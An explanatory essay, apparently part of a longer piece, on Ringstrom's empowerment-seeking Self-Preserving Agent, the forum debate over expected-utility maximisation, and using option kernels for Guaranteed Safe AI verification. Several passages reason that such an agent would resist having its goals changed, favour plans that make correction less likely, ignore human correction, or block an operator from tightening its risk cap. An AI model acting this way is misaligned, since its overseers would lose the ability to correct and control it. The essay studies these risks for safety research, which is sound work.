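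Safety researchers expect something similar from agents with ordinary goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any intelligent system tends to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions still pursue them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They found that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of the change and judges the future by its current utility function. Such an agent won't carelessly change its own goals, but it also has a reason to resist an operator who wants to change them. An agent with a limited task has this reason only until the task is done, whereas SPA always has it, because control over its future is its goal and not just a means.

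A designer could set the constraint function to 0 for any action that tampers with the switch, and the planner would then treat tampering as failure. This would cover only the forms of tampering the designer thought of. The agent would still favour whichever remaining plans happen to make a correction less likely.

David Abel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues have proved a result that bears on this worry. They define plasticity as the mirror image of empowerment, so that it measures how much an agent's observations influence its later actions. Over any stretch of time, the two have a joint limit:

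$$\text{empowerment} + \text{plasticity} \le m$$

The limit $m$ depends on how many actions and observations are possible and on how long the stretch is. No agent can maximise both its empowerment and its ability to respond to what it observes. Hadi reports that Abel compares this to three musicians improvising together, where a violinist who fully controls the session cannot respond to the other two. An agent close to maximum empowerment would likewise have little ability to respond to what it observes, including a human's correction.

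Abel suggests that this tension may matter for designing safe and cooperative agents, but the theorem does not show that SPA must ignore its operator, because an agent well below the limit can increase both quantities. Abel also focuses on the influence an agent actually exerts, while valence concerns the influence it could exert, and an agent can keep many options open while it listens. The off-switch calculation is a more direct reason for concern because it follows from SPA's own rule for choosing plans.

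People can also use empowerment to assess an agent without making it the agent's motive. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner developed EELMA, an algorithm that estimates the empowerment of language-model agents, and they propose it as a capability test that needs no hand-written tasks. An overseer could use such an estimate to notice that a system is gaining control.

An agent could instead maximise someone else's empowerment. In the seminar that Hadi summarises, Gopnik described a caregiver as someone who tries to do this for another person over many years. A robot that did this for its operator would have a reason to leave the off switch alone, because disabling it would take an option away from the operator. The robot would need a model of what the operator can do, and it would still have the problem of the light switches, since it might give the operator many settings to control when the operator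 only wanted one door opened.

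## From planning theory to AI safety

In January 2023, users of an AI safety forum discussed Ringstrom's Self-Preserving Agent (SPA) and whether it changes what we should expect of very capable agents. More than two years later, he and Schrater presented his work as a way to verify what an agent will do. Ringstrom's own work on safety is based on the option kernels.

### A challenge to expected utility

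On 12 January 2023 Roman Leventov, an independent researcher on agency and alignment, posted a link to *Reward is not Necessary* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical work on AI safety. Leventov wrote that people in AI safety regard expected-utility maximisation as the "limit" of agency, and that Ringstrom's paper shows they are wrong. The post drew little discussion. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the forum, lists it with 17 points and two comments, compared with 367 points for another post from the same day.

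An expected-utility maximiser gives every outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's choices fit this description if its preferences between gambles meet a few conditions. One condition rules out circular preferences. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with its original drink and less money. On this view, agents become more like expected-utility maximisers as they grow more capable and stop making such mistakes.

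Leventov's evidence was a passage in which Ringstrom compares SPA with multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent has a separate value function for each objective. A value function adds up rewards over time, whereas SPA treats each objective as a system with its own states, like the badger's water level. Ringstrom's example is a video game in which the player can carry at most 999 coins. If the agent simply gets a reward for every coin, the total keeps growing after the wallet is full, but a wallet with states from 0 to 999 stops at its limit. The agent can also check the wallet when deciding what to do, and spend the coins on a later task.

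One commenter replied that reward and utility are different concepts, and that idealised agents may still tend towards maximising expected utility even if nobody needs reward to build an agent. Leventov, who read "value function" as another name for "utility function", answered that the passage already refuted this. Leventov argued that an agent that always seeks empowerment can't be maximising some quantity over its lifetime, because the sum of empowerment over time isn't a meaningful amount of information.

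The commenter was right to distinguish reward from utility. Reward arrives step by step and the agent adds it up, while utility ranks whole outcomes and need not be a sum. A utility function can give the same number to every outcome in which the wallet is full. A reward can also account for the wallet's limit if the state includes the wallet and the agent earns 1 only when its balance goes up. The coin example is a good reason to put the wallet in the model, but it doesn't rule out utility.

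### Can a utility function describe SPA?

A single decision by SPA can be described as expected-utility maximisation if we define a state's utility as its empowerment. Under the 2025 formula, SPA in effect picks the plan that is expected to leave it with the most empowerment. This utility comes from the agent's own model instead of an outside signal, but the definition of utility allows that. The definition also doesn't require utilities to add up to a sensible amount of information.

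A lifetime of decisions is harder to describe. Suppose one plan takes the badger to a place with 4 bits of empowerment, from which every later plan leads to 1 bit. Another takes it to a place with 3 bits, and from there to 5. A badger that looks one plan ahead chooses the first and ends up with 1 bit, so it isn't maximising its final empowerment. Some other utility function will still fit, such as one that gives 1 to the exact history the badger produces and 0 to every other history. But we can construct such a function for any fixed behaviour, including a stone's, so we can't use it to predict what the badger will do next.

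An argument against expected utility therefore has to specify which outcomes the utility function may refer to, then find choices that no such function can explain. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach to reward in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, where they set out to specify the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Building SPA without a reward signal proves that the signal isn't needed to build it, but not that SPA's choices violate any of these requirements.

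In a related forum discussion, another commenter defended expected utility on different grounds. An agent that can rewrite itself might replace its own decision rule, and expected-utility maximisation is perhaps close to a rule that such an agent would keep. A wider class of agents may have fewer stable properties for researchers to rely on. SPA doesn't address this point, because its formula ranks plans for acting in the world, not plans for changing the formula.

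Much of the case for worrying about advanced AI doesn't depend on who is right. *Why The Focus on Expected Utility Maximisers?*, a forum question, expresses doubt that training produces utility maximisers but still treats AI as an existential threat, because many kinds of goal-directed system have reasons to seek power. Leventov likewise noted that agents like SPA could converge on the same intermediate goals as utility maximisers. Leventov prefers the theory of Active Inference, in which agents act to make their beliefs about themselves and the world come true, but finds it "far from obvious" that such agents would accept human correction.

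### Guaranteed Safe AI

Ringstrom bases his case for the safety value of his work on verification. In June 2025, Ringstrom and Schrater cited safety researchers who want to extend verification to entire world models, and argued that doing so requires planners whose representations show what events an agent might cause. On his website, as of December 2025, Ringstrom describes Guaranteed Safe AI as a call for algorithms that can check probabilistically whether an agent's policy meets its task specifications and safety constraints.

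Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the programme because testing can miss serious failures. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of release. If a driverless car covers a million miles without intervention, that is good evidence of how it performs in those driving conditions, but the evidence weakens if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

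Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally with the level of risk set by collective deliberation. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Without the world model, a verifier could check that a robot's motor commands stay below a certain force, but not whether the movement will injure someone.

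### Where the option kernels would fit

In Ringstrom and Schrater's theory, the linked transition tables would serve as the world model. The constraint function would define violations, which is part of the specification, but someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept. The verifier would get its numbers from the success and failure kernels.

Those numbers are fairly easy to check. Once the policy is fixed, a separate program can check each entry against the entries for the next states without repeating the search for the policy, so nobody has to trust the planner's arithmetic.

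The failure kernel needs more care because it counts broken constraints and dead ends together. The verifier can separate them by checking the constraint function at the final state, which the kernel records. The forecast also stops when the option ends. A badger stranded at a dead end hasn't broken a constraint yet, but it may die of thirst soon afterwards. Guaranteed Safe AI requires a model of all future effects that matter to the specification, so the verifier would have to forecast what happens to the badger after the option ends.

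Verifying a plan does not make it safe either. The badger's best plan for its delivery breaks a constraint with probability 0.7. A verifier could confirm that probability, and would then have to reject the plan under any reasonable limit on risk.

Every such guarantee is only as accurate as the world model it relies on. The thirsty badger's 0.64 chance of reaching the lake in two steps, before its water runs out, assumes that one step in five fails. If the ground is rougher and two steps in five fail, the chance is actually $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The verifier's calculation would be correct for its model but would make the badger's risk of dying look much lower than it is.

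Dalrymple and colleagues account for this by having the verifier use a set of models. If the failure rate could be between one in five and two in five, the verifier should guarantee only 0.36. The OKBEs use a single model, so they would need an extension to do the same. A range of failure rates still wouldn't help if every model omitted a hazard, such as a crocodile in the lake.

Writing the specification is also difficult. In a grid world, the designer can simply mark a square as fire, but a rule that an AI system must never harm a person needs formal definitions of harm and of causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to write. They suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, when no single one is adequate.

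### Changing the decision rule at test time

Ringstrom wrote on the same website that he was building agents whose "underlying decision theory can be modified at test-time", meaning after training, when the agent is in use. He wants agents to be able to use various decision theories relevant to safe AI, not only "expected value theory". In philosophy, "decision theory" often refers to disputes about how an agent should treat the causes and the evidence behind its choices. Ringstrom's contrast with expected value suggests he means rules for weighing risks, but he doesn't give an example.

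Little else about the project is public. The website doesn't link to a paper on it, and a web search found no page about Ringstrom from MATS, the research programme he was then attending. SensorimotorAI describes his December 2025 talk as an introduction to option kernels and empowerment. He may have published work on the project since then.

A made-up example shows why the kernels would suit this purpose. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.95 and breaks a constraint with probability 0.05. Plan B succeeds with probability 0.85 and never breaks a constraint, but otherwise ends somewhere from which the agent can't reach the goal. The choice between them depends on the rule:

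| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise success | 0.95 | 0.85 | A |
| Maximise success, with violations capped at 0.01 | Not allowed | 0.85 | B |
| Success minus 1 × violation | 0.90 | 0.85 | A |
| Success minus 3 × violation | 0.80 | 0.85 | B |

If the penalty is $c$, plan A scores $0.95 - 0.05c$, so the agent switches to B once $c$ exceeds 2. An operator could change the penalty or impose the cap without recomputing either plan, because the kernels record success, violation and dead ends separately. A planner that had stored only A's score of 0.90 could not do this, because a plan that succeeds with probability 0.90 and never breaks a constraint has the same score, but a higher penalty would affect only A.

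The new rule can choose only among plans the agent has kept. If A and B are options for the same goal, the OKBEs keep only A, so an operator who later imposed the cap would find no acceptable plan in the library. The project therefore seems to depend on the risk-calibrated sets of options that Ringstrom and Schrater had not yet developed in 2025.

The cap also bears on Leventov's argument. The penalty rule still maximizes expected utility, with 1 for success, $-c$ for a violation and 0 for a dead end, but the cap does not. Suppose the agent must name a plan now, but has only a one-in-ten chance of being allowed to carry it out, and otherwise stays safely where it is. Plan A's risk of a violation falls to 0.005, which is under the cap, so the agent names A, although it would choose B if it were certain to be allowed to act. No utilities for these outcomes can explain both choices, because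 dividing both plans' chances by ten doesn't change which has the higher expected utility.

So an agent with a cap is a better counterexample to expected utility than SPA, at least if utility can depend only on these outcomes. A defender of expected utility could reply that the reversal is a fault in the cap. The cap also has a practical weakness, because it applies to one plan at a time. An agent that carries out ten plans, each with an independent 0.01 risk of a violation, has an almost 0.10 probability of breaking a constraint at least once.

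An adjustable rule would also need protection. Anyone who can tighten the cap can presumably loosen it, and a guarantee for the agent under one rule doesn't carry over to another. If the agent maximised success and its world model included the operator's decision to change the rule, it would predict that the cap lowers its chance of success from 0.95 to 0.85, and would have a reason to prevent the change.
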